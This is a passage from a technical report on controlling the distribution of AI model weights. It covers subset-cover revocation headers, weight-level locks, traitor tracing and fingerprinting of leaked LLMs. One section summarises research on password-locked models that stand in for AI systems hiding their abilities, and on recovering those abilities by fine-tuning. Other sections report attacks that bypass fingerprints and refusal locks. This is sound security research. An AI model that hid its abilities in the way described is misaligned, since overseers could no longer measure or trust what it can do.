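This saves nothing if K has 128 bits, since K already fills a block. With the 56-bit keys that Naor and colleagues use as their example, each encrypted key takes 7 bytes. They argue that it may not be worth making one disc very hard to break, as long as the long-lived keys stay safe. That reasoning suits a model poorly, because attackers have been able to search 2^56 keys since the late 1990s, and a thief who finds K has permanent access to the whole release.

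Naor and colleagues also suggest a partial remedy, all-or-nothing encryption, in which nobody can read any block of the content without decrypting all of it. Each guess at K takes as much work as decrypting the entire file. A 4 GB model has about 2^28 blocks of 16 bytes, so searching 56-bit keys would take about 2^84 steps. A 100 KB model has only 6,250 blocks, so the search would take about 2^69 steps. The remedy is therefore weakest for small models, which most need a short header. It also prevents a program from decrypting one tensor at a time, and the method they cite roughly triples the work of legitimate decryption.

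Dropping the group names is a safer way to shrink the header. The list of revoked devices fully determines the cover, so the developer could include that list, which takes 25 KB or less, and put the encrypted keys in an agreed order. Each device would work out the cover and find its own place in it. This would reduce the largest subset-difference header from 480 KB to about 345 KB. Using 56-bit keys as well would reduce it to about 165 KB, which is still larger than the tiny model.

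### Sending each device only its own entry

A device uses one entry in the header and ignores the rest. The other entries can therefore be removed by an intermediary between the developer and the device, such as a phone that updates a sensor, a gateway in a factory or a technician's laptop. The intermediary needs the device's number to do this but no secret, because the names in the header are public.

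The device must still be able to check the trimmed header, which a hash tree would allow. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. To prove that one entry out of 19,999 belongs to the signed header, the laptop sends the entry with 15 other hashes of 32 bytes each. Together these take 504 bytes, or under 0.6 KB with a signature, which is less than 1% of a 100 KB model.

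Nobody seems to have published this method for model files, though both of its parts are standard. It does not work for files that the developer distributes in bulk without knowing who will use them, as on a disc or a public download page. A site with fifty sensors could still use one file, with at most fifty entries and their proofs.

### Revoking a whole batch

Block revocation saves the most space when a leak affects whole production runs. If a factory leaks the keys of ten batches of 1,024 devices, and each batch fills a complete subtree, each batch counts as one revoked leaf. Subset difference then needs at most 19 entries, or 456 bytes. Revoking the same 10,240 devices could take 491 KB if they were scattered over the tree.

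The batches have to line up with the tree, because a run of 1,000 devices that starts at an arbitrary leaf can break into as many as 15 smaller subtrees, each of which counts as a separate revocation. A developer can avoid this by starting every batch at a multiple of 1,024, with 24 leaves unused after each batch.

A developer can also revoke only part of a batch. Naor and colleagues prove that after removing any m subset-difference groups, at most 3m − 1 groups cover everyone else. For example, the developer could revoke a leaked batch except for one customer's block of 64 machines, which the customer has shown were never exposed. The revoked machines form one group, so the header needs two entries, one for everyone outside the batch and one for those 64 machines.

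Revoking uncompromised devices to save space is hard to justify for a large model. Suppose thieves hold the keys of 100 devices in a batch of 1,024. Revoking the 100 individually takes at most 199 entries, or 4.8 KB, whereas revoking the whole batch takes one entry but locks out 924 legitimate owners. For a 4 GB model, saving 4.8 KB isn't worth locking them out. For a 100 KB model, it might make sense if the owners can easily get new keys, or if the developer suspects that most of the other keys have leaked too.

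*Subset-difference broadcast encryption with blacklisting* (Geagan and Ponceleon, 2022), an IBM patent, describes a variation that builds the lists of groups by blacklisting groups that correspond to compromised devices and splitting others. The patent office classes it under content protection and key distribution, and its abstract does not mention AI models.

### Growth over the years

A revoked leaf has to stay revoked in every later release, so r never falls unless the keys expire. Each device revoked at random adds about 30 bytes to every later header. At 2,000 revocations a year, the header would grow by about 60 KB a year and reach 1.2 MB after twenty years. A language model's file could accommodate this growth indefinitely. Anyone planning a fleet of small sensors should estimate r for the end of the product's life, when the header will be longest.

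Replacing keys also uses up leaves, because each cloned device requires one permanent revocation and a new leaf for its honest owner. The developer therefore needs spare leaves from the start, since the tree is hard to expand once devices hold its keys.

Spare leaves take up little space. Doubling the tree to 2^21 leaves adds 21 labels to each device, or 336 bytes. A tree with 2^30 leaves, a thousand times the size of the fleet, would need 466 secrets (7.5 KB) in each device. The unassigned leaves form one block at the end of the tree. Excluding them counts as at most 30 extra revocations and adds at most about 1.4 KB to the header.

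Starting again with a new tree requires distributing much more data. The simplest offline method is to put new labels for every permitted device into one artefact, with each set encrypted for its device. At 3,376 bytes per set, the labels take up 3.5 GB, almost as much as the language model. The devices would also have to store the new labels, so they would no longer be stateless receivers, and a device that missed this release could not open later ones. New keys could instead be issued over a period of years, as devices are serviced or replaced.

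### A list that the device checks itself

A revocation list is much shorter than a header. With 2^20 devices, each device number takes 20 bits, so a plain list of 10,000 revoked devices is 25 KB. The developer signs the list and puts it in the model file, and the program on the device does not load the model if the device's number is on the list.

A Bloom filter can shorten the list further. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. For each revoked device, the developer applies about ten hash functions to the device's number to pick positions in the row, and sets the bits there to one. A device hashes its own number the same way and treats itself as revoked if all the bits at its positions are ones. This check catches every revoked device, but it sometimes flags a device that hasn't been revoked, because other devices may have set the same bits. For r revoked devices and a false-positive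 rate p, the filter needs about 1.44 · r · log₂(1/p) bits, which is about 18 KB for 10,000 revoked devices and p = 0.1%.

With 1,038,576 honest devices, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would lock out about 1,000 of them in every release. If the developer picked new hash functions for each release, different devices would be locked out each time, and an honest device would have about a 6% chance of being locked out at least once over sixty monthly releases.

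The developer can avoid these lock-outs because it knows every device's number. It can test the whole fleet before publishing and add the 1,000 or so wrongly caught devices as exceptions, which takes another 2.6 KB. A better method is to sort the revoked numbers and store only the gaps between them. With suitable coding, this takes about 10 KB, which is less than the filter, and identifies the revoked devices without error.

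Bloom filters make more sense where identifiers are long. In *Atlas*, Goutam, Chowdhury and Rahmati (2026) give each connected device a 128-bit identifier and a certificate, a signed statement of identity that other companies' equipment can check. A plain list of 10,000 such identifiers would take 160 KB. The researchers consider ordinary revocation lists impractical for small devices because the lists are large, change often and require network access. In their design, each manufacturer therefore publishes a compressed filter of its revoked certificates, which gateways use to reject compromised devices without contacting a server.

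A revocation list works at a gateway because the gateway's operator wants to refuse stolen devices and the thief does not control the gateway. A model running offline on its owner's machine has no such gateway. The machine under suspicion must check the list for its own number, and a holder with an altered copy of the program can skip the check.

Schoen (2025) draws a similar contrast in *encrypted broadcasts*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. Pay-per-view broadcasters periodically send messages that affect whether a receiver can, or will, decrypt the programme. Some messages may simply be commands for a receiver with a given number to stop, although Schoen did not remember how common this is. Disc makers instead use subset-difference trees.

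Even unaltered software can apply a revocation list incorrectly. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis wrote a Raspberry Pi program that accepts bundles of documents only from publishers whose signing keys have not been revoked. Their first version accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted, but checked only whether the key named in the bundle had been revoked. A bundle signed with a revoked key could pass by naming the current key. They found the mistake in review, corrected it and retested the program. Its owner wanted the check to work, whereas the holder of a stolen model would not.

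A header does not rely on the software to make that decision. A revoked device has no key that opens any entry, so it cannot recover K even if the loader has a bug or someone deliberately changes it. The header takes 300 to 480 KB, while a plain list would take 25 KB.

A list can be enough if a TEE checks it before releasing K and the holder cannot change the TEE's software. This would suit a tiny model, for which even 10 KB adds noticeably to the size. But if a thief extracts the device key from the TEE, the thief's own program can open the file without checking the list. A header still blocks that key if the developer knows of the theft.

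### Published schemes for AI models

Two arXiv searches and a web search that returned patents found no published scheme that puts a subset-cover header on an AI model file, so there are no parameters to compare with the figures above. The searches did not separately cover ePrint, the main archive for cryptography preprints, which could contain such a scheme. The closest uses of the tree on small devices protect messages. JEDI is one example, and Kumar and colleagues also worked out a subset-difference version of it.

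Several works on AI models address related problems without using a cover. The patent *Methods, systems, apparatuses, and devices for facilitating secure updating* (Adolphe, Jackson and Popov, 2025) describes a system for updating machine-learning models securely. The patent office classifies it mostly under network security, which suggests that it protects updates in transit. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* leaves rules for replacing and revoking keys to future work.

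*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) includes revocation. Its scheme reorders and rescales a model's stored weights, and a bundle of secret values reverses these changes. The bundle takes tens of kilobytes for a small image classifier and just under a megabyte for the largest models tested. Each model file has a key-version tag, and the loader refuses out-of-date versions. This revokes a whole version at once, and it works only if the loader enforces the rule and has a record that a newer version exists. The developer can also make a separate bundle for each device, but at tens of kilobytes each, a million bundles would take tens of gigabytes, too much to distribute in one file.

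*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest match, KeyObf, which is designed for models that run on other people's devices. Every user gets the same altered model, in which some layers produce wrongly scaled results. Each user also gets a small credential file containing the numbers that correct the scaling, encrypted under that user's own key. These numbers are the same for everybody, so they serve as a model key K, and each credential is in effect one header entry in a separate file.

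These credentials are larger than a header entry. KeyObf stores one 8-byte number for each output feature at ten places in the network. ResNet20, the smallest image classifier that Song and colleagues tested, normally has 16 to 64 features per layer, so a credential would take roughly 1.3 to 5.1 KB. Storing a credential for every permitted device in a single artefact would take 1.3 to 5.3 GB. If the developer instead encrypted the numbers once under a short key K and wrapped K for a subset cover, the total would be about 485 KB.

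Song and colleagues explain how to add a user, which requires only a new user key and a new credential. Removing a user is harder, because that user's software has already decrypted the correcting numbers, which work with everyone's copy. The developer would need to issue a new release with new numbers.

KeyObf derives both the correcting numbers and the user keys from one master key and a random salt chosen for each model. If the developer keeps the salt for the next release, the correcting numbers at the same places stay the same, and a removed user can open the new release. If the developer changes the salt, every user's key changes too, and an offline device has to receive its new key through a secure channel. Song and colleagues also assume that authorised users never share their keys on purpose, although such sharing is one of the main reasons for revoking a user. If the developer derived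 the user keys from a separate, permanent salt, each device would have a long-term key, and the developer could exclude chosen devices from each new release with an ordinary subset-cover header.

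## Locks placed inside the weights

With KeyObf, every user receives the same altered model, and each permitted user also receives the numbers that repair it. Other methods also leave a model working badly, or without some ability, until someone applies a key. File encryption hides every weight from people without the key, whereas these locks usually let them run part of the model. A developer can therefore sell different abilities from one file, so a hospital might get a model that answers medical questions but cannot write code. Anyone who has the file can also train the model further, which is how an earlier kind of lock failed.

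### Passwords in the prompt

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, a model with about seven billion weights imitated a much weaker one. The locked models were stand-ins for models that hide their abilities, and the researchers used them to test ways of bringing those abilities out, not to protect models.

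They then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on correct answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the locked performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one ability also unlocked others, including some locked under different passwords. Recovery was weaker when the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate. The password controlled when the model used an ability but did not remove the ability from the weights.

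Passwords are also hard to revoke. If all customers share one, the developer can cancel it only by retraining the model to require a new one and sending everyone a new file. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) adds that people can guess a password or extract it from the weights, then pass it on.

### Removing the most influential weights

With ADALOC, the method in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, the developer ranks the neurons (basic computing units) in each layer by the total size of their weights and sets the weights of the top 5% to zero. The original values are the key, and an authorised program unlocks the model by writing them back. Anyone can see where the zeros are, but the lock does not depend on hiding their positions.

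The researchers tested ADALOC on models that classify images or short texts. An image model with 100 categories had 81.4% accuracy when unlocked and 1.2% when locked. A text model with four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3%. Both locked scores are close to what guessing would achieve.

Their theoretical argument is less convincing than these results. Removing the largest 5% of a layer's weights removes at least 5% of their summed squares. The main term in an upper bound on the variance of the network's output therefore shrinks, over L layers, to at most

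(1 − 0.05)^L

of its former value. This is about 0.0004 for 152 layers but 0.54 for 12. Smaller outputs do not necessarily make a classifier less accurate either, since it picks whichever category has the largest output.

ADALOC's main advantage over earlier locks of this kind is that it survives updates. Fine-tuning a locked model for a new task can repair the damage that locked it. The researchers locked a model that recognised handwritten digits, then adapted it to the 100-category task. Under three earlier schemes, the adapted model reached 76–87% accuracy without the key. ADALOC allows training to change only the key weights, so the rest of the model stays as it was. Its adapted model reached 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it. This restriction lowers accuracy on some tasks. One language model was about eight percentage points less accurate at classifying tweets than it would have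 been after ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers also gave an attacker the locked model and up to 20% of the training data. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to at most 28.3% on any of three image tasks, compared with about 90% for an authorised user. On CIFAR-10, one of these tasks, the attacker had 10,000 images and reached 26.6%. Training a new model on those images should give far better accuracy, so this was probably not the strongest attack. The researchers did not test models that generate text, and they suggest that such models may have less stable sets of key weights.

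ADALOC gives all authorised users the same values, so the developer cannot cancel one person's key to an existing release. The researchers recommend changing the key after every update, so that a leaked key does not open later versions. They also suggest storing the values in a TEE and using a master key to control access to parts of them. They leave revocation to future work, along with ways to split the key among several parties so that one leak would not expose all of it.

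ADALOC suits revocation at the next release quite well. An update consists entirely of new key values, so the developer can send those to every device except the revoked one and leave the other 95% of the model unchanged. The revoked device can still run the previous version by using its old key values with that 95%.

### A separate key for each ability

In *SECNEURON*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) encrypt a language model neuron by neuron, and each customer can decrypt only the neurons for its permitted tasks.

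The developer first has to find out which neurons matter for which task. SecNeuron measures how active neuron n is, on average, on examples of task t, and calls this I(t, n). It then scores the neuron by

I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n)

where the maximum is over all the other tasks t′, and λ sets how heavily to penalise neurons that other tasks also use. The highest-scoring neurons for each task receive that task's lock. Some neurons still matter for several tasks, so the developer groups neurons by the exact combination of tasks they serve and gives each group its own key. Permission for any task in the combination is enough to open the group.

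SecNeuron protects the group keys with attribute-based encryption, a form of public-key encryption in which the developer attaches a rule to each encrypted item. The rule might require the customer to be a hospital with a licence. Each customer's private key encodes that customer's attributes and decrypts only the items whose rules those attributes satisfy. The program then removes any neurons it could not decrypt, because their scrambled values would disrupt the rest of the model.

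The researchers measured how often the model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly. With all tasks unlocked, OPT-6.7b, a model with 6.7 billion weights, scored 71.7% on code and 60.7% on emails. With those two tasks locked, it scored 25.0% and 28.9%, while its scores on health, maths and stories fell by less than four points. For a customer with no permissions, it scored 0% on every task.

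The lock was weaker on a larger model, Gemma-2-27b. In one test that locked health and code, the model still predicted 50.8% of code tokens correctly, down from 82.0%. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can score above 35% and still be unable to write meaningful code. In a separate test on malicious code, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%.

They prove that a customer cannot read the locked neurons without breaking the encryption. The customer might still restore the ability by fine-tuning the remaining neurons, and their experiments did not test this attack. The results for password-locked models make this omission important, although those models still contained the full ability and a partly decrypted model does not.

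Changing a customer's permissions takes 0.006 seconds of computation and a new 694-byte private key, whereas resending OPT-6.7b would take 6.4 GB. This works well for adding an ability. To remove one, somebody has to make sure the customer no longer has the old private key, which still opens the same file. Wang and colleagues give the example of a phone switching to a child mode, where a parent or the phone's software could delete the key. They give no way to cancel a key whose holder wants to keep it.

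Customers who combine their keys can open any task that at least one of them has permission to use, but no others. For example, a customer with permission for health and another with permission for code can share keys to get both abilities, and a group whose permissions cover every task can rebuild the whole model. Wang and colleagues treat such sharing as outside the scope of their protection and suggest using the access rules or a TEE to prevent it.

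### A secret rearrangement of the weights

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose publishing a model that anyone can run, with some abilities available only to people who have a key. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges a neuron or an attention head (a larger component that relates words to one another) with one in a different layer. Together the swaps move about 5% of the weights. The model works in both arrangements, but it has the restricted abilities only after the swaps.

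A developer can't add this kind of lock to a finished model. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore trained new models with 180 million and 650 million weights, in two stages:

1. They trained both arrangements on ordinary text. Only the secret arrangement could change the movable weights, so the public one learned to depend mainly on the other 95%.
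2. They froze that 95% and trained the movable weights on restricted material through the secret arrangement, with a penalty for changing the public model's behaviour.

The researchers trained one model to follow instructions. In a comparison judged by another language model, its answers won over 85% of the time with the key and about 15% without it. A second model memorised facts about 400 invented people and recalled every fact with the key and none without it. The second arrangement can add as little as 5% to the computing in the first training stage, and the public model needs about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

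Fine-tuning did not break this lock, although it had broken passwords. An attacker who trained the public arrangement on half of the invented people learned nothing about the other half. Applying a random part of the key revealed almost nothing until that part exceeded 90% of the key. These tests cover secret facts, but an attacker may be able to teach the public model a general skill directly, since the researchers taught instruction-following with a public dataset. The lock is therefore more useful for abilities that depend on data the attacker cannot obtain. The movable weights tend to differ in size from the rest, which helps an attacker locate them but not work out the swaps. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security and describe their largest models as much smaller than leading ones.

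The users of each restricted level share a single key. El Feghali and colleagues say that real deployments will need careful key management, but they do not describe how to replace a key or cancel one user's access.

To keep someone with the old file and key out of a new release, the developer needs a different set of swaps, which means repeating the first training stage. That stage took three and a half days on eight data-centre GPUs for the 650-million-weight model and would be very expensive for a large one. Shuffling the neurons within each layer and publishing the result with a new list of positions would not be enough. The shuffle would not change what the model computes, but anyone with the old file and key could match the neurons by their weights and update the list.

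The developer might instead prepare several keys in advance. El Feghali and colleagues trained one model with three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights, and later used them to add German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. They intended the keys for three levels of access, each including those below it. A developer could use them for three successive releases, putting each release's new abilities behind a key that nobody has received yet. Nobody has tested the method for this purpose, and the developer could exclude earlier users from only as many releases as there are keys.

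### Refusals added on a server

Locket, a system by He and colleagues, works the other way round. The basic model has all the abilities, and the provider adds an adapter for each one a customer has not paid for, which makes the model refuse requests that need it. Customers send prompts to the provider's server and never receive the model.

The researchers trained each adapter to refuse even when they disturbed the model's internal calculations in ways that encouraged it to answer. Combining several adapters at first made the model refuse almost everything, so they limited the combination's strength to roughly that of the strongest single adapter. Locking maths on a seven-billion-weight model cut its accuracy on maths problems from 40% to 0%, while its score for writing database queries stayed above 90%. Permitted abilities lost at most 7% in the main tests, which covered four abilities, and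 the researchers report losses of no more than 15% with eight. Attacks using specially written prompts succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against a password lock.

Revocation is simple in this setting. The provider removes an ability from the customer's account, and at the next login its server takes about a second to attach the corresponding adapter. Customers have no password to share, although they could presumably still share an account.

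None of this carries over to an offline copy. If the developer shipped the basic model and the adapters separately, the holder could leave out the adapters. The developer could merge the adapters into the weights first, but He and colleagues note that people with access to the weights have reactivated locked features by fine-tuning. They exclude this attack because their customers can't access the weights.

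### Sending these keys to chosen devices

ADALOC, SecNeuron and the secret rearrangement all need a way to deliver their keys only to permitted devices. A subset-cover header can do this, as it could for KeyObf's correcting numbers, although none of the three proposals uses one. K would then protect the method's own key instead of the whole model.

| Method | What K would protect | Approximate size | Does a new release shut out someone with the old key? |
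|---|---|---|---|
| ADALOC | The missing weight values | 200 MB for a 4 GB model | Yes, from the new values |
| SecNeuron | The keys to the groups of neurons | 1.4 KB for five tasks | Yes, if the neuron keys are new |
| Secret rearrangement | The list of swaps | 13 KB for 650 million weights, 272 KB for 100 billion | Only if the release uses swaps that person has not seen |

The header itself would be the same size as for an encrypted model file.

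SecNeuron would need a separate K for each task, because customers have different permissions. The developer could also give each task its own tree, containing only the devices of customers who bought that task. With one tree for all devices, the developer would have to treat those without permission for a task as revoked, and the header would become very long if half the customers had not bought the task. If each tree had room for a million devices, a device with three tasks would store three sets of labels, about 10 KB in total.

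For revocation alone, encrypting the whole file is simpler and exposes less to a thief. An ADALOC file leaves 95% of the weights readable, and later attacks may make better use of them. Locks in the weights make more sense when the developer also wants to sell abilities separately or publish part of a model.

These methods have the same limit as file encryption. Once a program writes ADALOC's values back or applies the secret swaps, the result is ordinary working weights. Rearranging the 650-million-weight model took under two milliseconds, and the holder could then save it and never need the key again. The same applies to neurons that SecNeuron has decrypted.

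A TEE could keep the restored weights from the holder, but only if the calculations that use them also run inside it. According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, the secure memory available to a protected program is typically around 10 MB. The missing values for a 4 GB model would need about twenty times that.

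## Finding out which copy to revoke

A header can shut out any device, but the developer has to know which one, and a copy that never connects sends back no information. A bank can spot a cloned card when somebody uses it in two cities within an hour. Two machines running the same model offline leave no such record, so the developer depends on evidence from other sources.

Sometimes the owner reports a machine stolen, and the developer only has to look up its leaf in the tree. Otherwise the developer has to identify the copy from whatever the thieves left or produced.

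| What turns up | What the developer can do | Whom this can identify |
|---|---|---|
| A seized machine | Check which header entries it can open | The leaf whose keys it has, but not whether it is the original or a clone |
| A pirate decoder, which opens new releases with stolen keys | Give it altered headers and see when it fails | A device whose keys it contains, though not always |
| A file of decrypted weights | Look for a fingerprint | The licensee who received that copy, if the copies differ |
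| A public service running the model | Send it prompts and study the answers | The same licensee, less reliably |
| The model key K, posted online | Nothing, since every device recovers the same K | Nobody |

### Testing a pirate decoder

Naor and colleagues describe a way to find out whose keys a decoder contains without taking it apart, which its makers may have made very difficult. They call it traitor tracing, and it works with any subset-cover scheme whose groups the developer can keep splitting. It needs no change to the devices' keys or to the way the developer writes headers:

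1. Write a header that covers every permitted device, and check that the decoder can open it.
2. Scramble the entries one after another from the left, so that each holds a random string in place of K. Once every entry is scrambled the decoder must fail, so it starts to fail somewhere along the way. The group whose entry made the difference contains a stolen key.
3. If that group is a single device, revoke it. If it is larger, split it into two groups.
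4. Write a new header with the changed groups and repeat, until the decoder cannot open the header at all.

The method doesn't wrongly identify groups whose keys weren't stolen. A decoder without a group's key cannot tell whether that group's entry holds K or a random string, so scrambling the entry cannot change what the decoder does unless its makers have broken the encryption. This is true even of decoders built to evade the test. For example, a decoder might open two entries and shut down if they disagree. It would shut down when the developer scrambles the first of the two, but that entry does belong to a group with a stolen key.

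Step 3 needs groups that split into two smaller groups of roughly equal size, each with its own key. Naor and colleagues call this the bifurcation property. A complete subtree splits exactly in half, and a subset difference splits so that the larger part has at most two thirds of the devices.

Suppose again that a fleet has eight devices in a complete-subtree scheme, and that a decoder contains all the keys of devices 2 (010) and 5 (101). The developer doesn't know this. The decoder uses the leftmost entry it can open.

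| Round | Groups in the header | The decoder starts to fail when the developer scrambles | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | root | Split the root |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | Split 0 |
| 3 | 00, 01, 1 | 01 | Split 01 |
| 4 | 00, 010, 011, 1 | 010 | Revoke device 2 |
| 5 | 00, 011, 1 | 1 | Split 1 |
| 6 | 00, 011, 10, 11 | 10 | Split 10 |
| 7 | 00, 011, 100, 101, 11 | 101 | Revoke device 5 |
| 8 | 00, 011, 100, 11 | It cannot open the header | Stop |

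Device 5 stays hidden until round 5 because the decoder uses device 2's keys for as long as they work. The last header is the same one the developer would have written if it had known about both thefts on the first day.

The developer can find the decisive entry by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, which takes about 14 tests per round for a header with 12,500 entries. With the subset difference method and a fleet of 2^20 devices, tracing one stolen device takes at most about 35 rounds, or some 500 tests, which a computer could run unattended.

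### Decoders that work only sometimes

When a decoder behaves randomly, the developer has to estimate how often it succeeds at each stage. If it opens an intact header with probability p and the header has m entries, scrambling at least one of the entries must lower the success rate by at least p/m. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to detect such a small drop grows roughly with m².

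Naor and colleagues ignore decoders that succeed less often than some threshold, for instance half the time. This is reasonable for disc players, since nobody wants one that rejects half their films. A model developer would need a much lower threshold, because the owner of a decoder that works one time in a hundred can run it until it succeeds, then keep the weights. The number of trials needed for tracing grows with the inverse square of the success rate, so tracing a decoder that works 1% of the time takes about 2,500 times as many trials as tracing one that works half the time.

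The method also assumes that the developer can reset the decoder after each test. Otherwise the decoder could detect an odd header and stop working permanently. A developer can run a software decoder in a simulated machine and restart it from a saved copy, but may get only one test with a sealed device that erases its keys.

### Disabling a decoder without naming anyone

Tracing can also fail to identify the leaking device. Suppose the pirate puts only the key of node 0 into the decoder, without the keys below it. The decoder opens a header that covers groups 0 and 1, but stops working when the developer splits 0 into 00 and 01, so the developer never learns which of devices 0 to 3 leaked the key.

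This works as well as a revocation against that decoder, and no honest owner loses access. But the developer can never use node 0's key again, and the pirate can release a second decoder with the key of node 01. Each new decoder uses up one of the stolen keys and gives the developer a better idea of where the keys came from.

This splitting lengthens the header. For subset difference, Naor and colleagues limit the growth by merging groups that no test has implicated, which keeps the header to at most 5t − 1 entries when the decoder has keys from t devices. For 100 devices that is 499 entries, compared with 199 if the developer already knew which devices to revoke, a difference of about 7 KB.

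Regrouping can also make an old decoder work again, because the new header may use a key that the decoder has. Naor and colleagues therefore test all the captured decoders together. A model developer could likewise keep every pirate program it has found and try each new header on all of them before shipping it.

### Fingerprints in leaked weights

A file of decrypted weights has no header to test. According to *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. The French company Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers".

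PPMoE, the paper's method for tracing such leaks, fingerprints each licensee's copy of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The developer gives every licensee a 16-letter code with four possible letters at each position, which allows 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, codes. The developer trains one small adapter for each letter at each position, 64 in all, and adds the 16 that spell a licensee's code to that licensee's weights. Each position has a secret phrase. When a prompt starts with that phrase, the adapter for that position makes the router more likely to pick a rarely used expert that stands for the letter.

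The developer can read the code from a leaked file in two ways. One is to run the model with the secret phrases and see which experts the router picks. The other is to subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and calculate which adapters account for the difference. Both methods recovered the full code from 50 marked copies of each of five models with 7 to 31 billion weights. In a separate test with 10,000 licensees, both identified the right one every time.

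Subtraction is more robust than the first method. When the researchers deleted the least-used half of the experts in the marked layers, subtraction still read every position correctly, while the first method read only 33–59% correctly. However, subtraction requires the developer to keep the original weights secret and never give any licensee an unmarked copy.

The researchers call the loss of quality negligible, which seems a little generous. The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original accuracy on average over four kinds of task, but one model's reading comprehension score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, and another's programming score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A few scores rose, so the drops may be partly noise.

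### A leaked model behind a public service

If a thief keeps the weights private and sells access to the model online, the developer can examine only what the service returns. PPMoE recovered the full code in 239 of 240 trials when the service revealed next-token probabilities along with its answers. When the service returned only text, PPMoE recovered the code in 234 of 240 trials, using 128 prompts per copy.

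Most fingerprints for this situation are pairs of a secret prompt and an unusual answer, which the developer teaches the model by fine-tuning. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 such pairs to Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred. The prompts are ordinary English, so a host cannot filter them out as gibberish. To choose an answer, the developer ranks the possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the most likely ones that together make up 80%, and picks one of the next three at random. The result is sensible but uncommon, so the model can learn it without much distortion.

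Large numbers help because a host who sees a fingerprint in a dispute can block it from then on. Nasery and colleagues treat each one as spent after a single test. They also help when some fingerprints fade. Of 8,192 fingerprints, just over 60% survived further fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions. An unrelated model gives any one of the secret answers with probability at most 1/3, and for M fingerprints with m correct answers, the chance of a false match is at most

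exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²)

If a suspect service answers 60 of 100 fingerprints correctly, this probability is less than one in a million. With 24,576 fingerprints, the developer could run about 245 tests of that size.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) aims to verify who owns a model even if its host edits the model's answers or shares the prompts they have seen. A registration authority keeps a secret encoder that scrambles sentences, and the owner trains the model to restore them. A judge can choose a new sentence for each dispute and accepts an answer that is close enough, using an error-correcting code to repair remaining errors. Xiong and colleagues report success in every case on 12 language models under more than ten attacks. However, the method doesn't identify which licensee leaked a model. A developer could presumably give each licensee's copy its own encoder key, but this would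 require a fine-tuning run for each copy.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a dishonest host could bypass ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. The success rate was 100% against eight of the schemes, and 94% and 65% against the other two. The ten include the scheme behind the 24,576 fingerprints, which comes partly from the same researchers, and Chain & Hash, which ties each secret prompt to its answer cryptographically so that nobody can falsely claim someone else's model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) describe Chain & Hash as resistant to deliberate removal in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

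PPMoE and iSeal were not among the ten, but the evidence for them comes from their designers' own tests. A developer should probably treat an answer from a hostile service as a lead and rely on a fingerprint only after obtaining the weights, because the bypass results concern services whose host controls every answer. A thief has no such control when the developer examines the weights directly.

### Licensees who combine their copies

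Several licensees can average their weights to blur the fingerprints. The averaged copy keeps any letter their codes share at full strength and the differing letters at reduced strength. Developers therefore use Tardos codes, which are chosen at random in a particular way and named after the computer scientist Gábor Tardos, so that they can still trace the averaged copy to the licensees who made it.

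The number of colluders that a developer can trace depends on the number of adapters and licensees. The table gives the largest group in which PPMoE identified at least one colluder in every trial. The researchers tested groups of up to 100.

| Code | Adapters | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 letters | 32 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 16 positions, 4 letters | 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
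| 12 positions, 16 letters | 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

With more licensees, it is more likely that two different groups would produce the same mixture, in which case PPMoE cannot identify anyone. These tests cover plain averaging, and colluders may find better ways to mix their copies.

Colluders who run a public service can put each prompt to all their copies and withhold any answer on which the copies disagree. If every copy had its own fingerprints, this would hide all of them. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies. In one experiment with 2,048 copies, each fingerprint went to 24.3% of them. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy has about 498, and any two copies share about 121. The developer gives each copy a point for each of its fingerprints that the service reveals, then accuses the copy with the most points. With more than 2,048 fingerprints,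 this identified one of three colluders almost every time.

The number of fingerprints needed to guarantee this for K colluders grows in proportion to 2^K · K^(K+1), which is about 770 times as large for five colluders as for three. Nasery and colleagues expect large groups to be rare, since a group of K has to run K models to answer each question. That argument doesn't apply to averaging, which takes very little work and leaves the colluders with one ordinary model.

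### A different file for every licensee

Marked copies can be quick to make. Training PPMoE's adapters, which the developer does once per release, took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single data-centre GPU. Each new copy then took 0.6 or 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. Methods that teach fingerprints by fine-tuning need a training run for each copy, which makes them impractical for more than a modest number of licensees.

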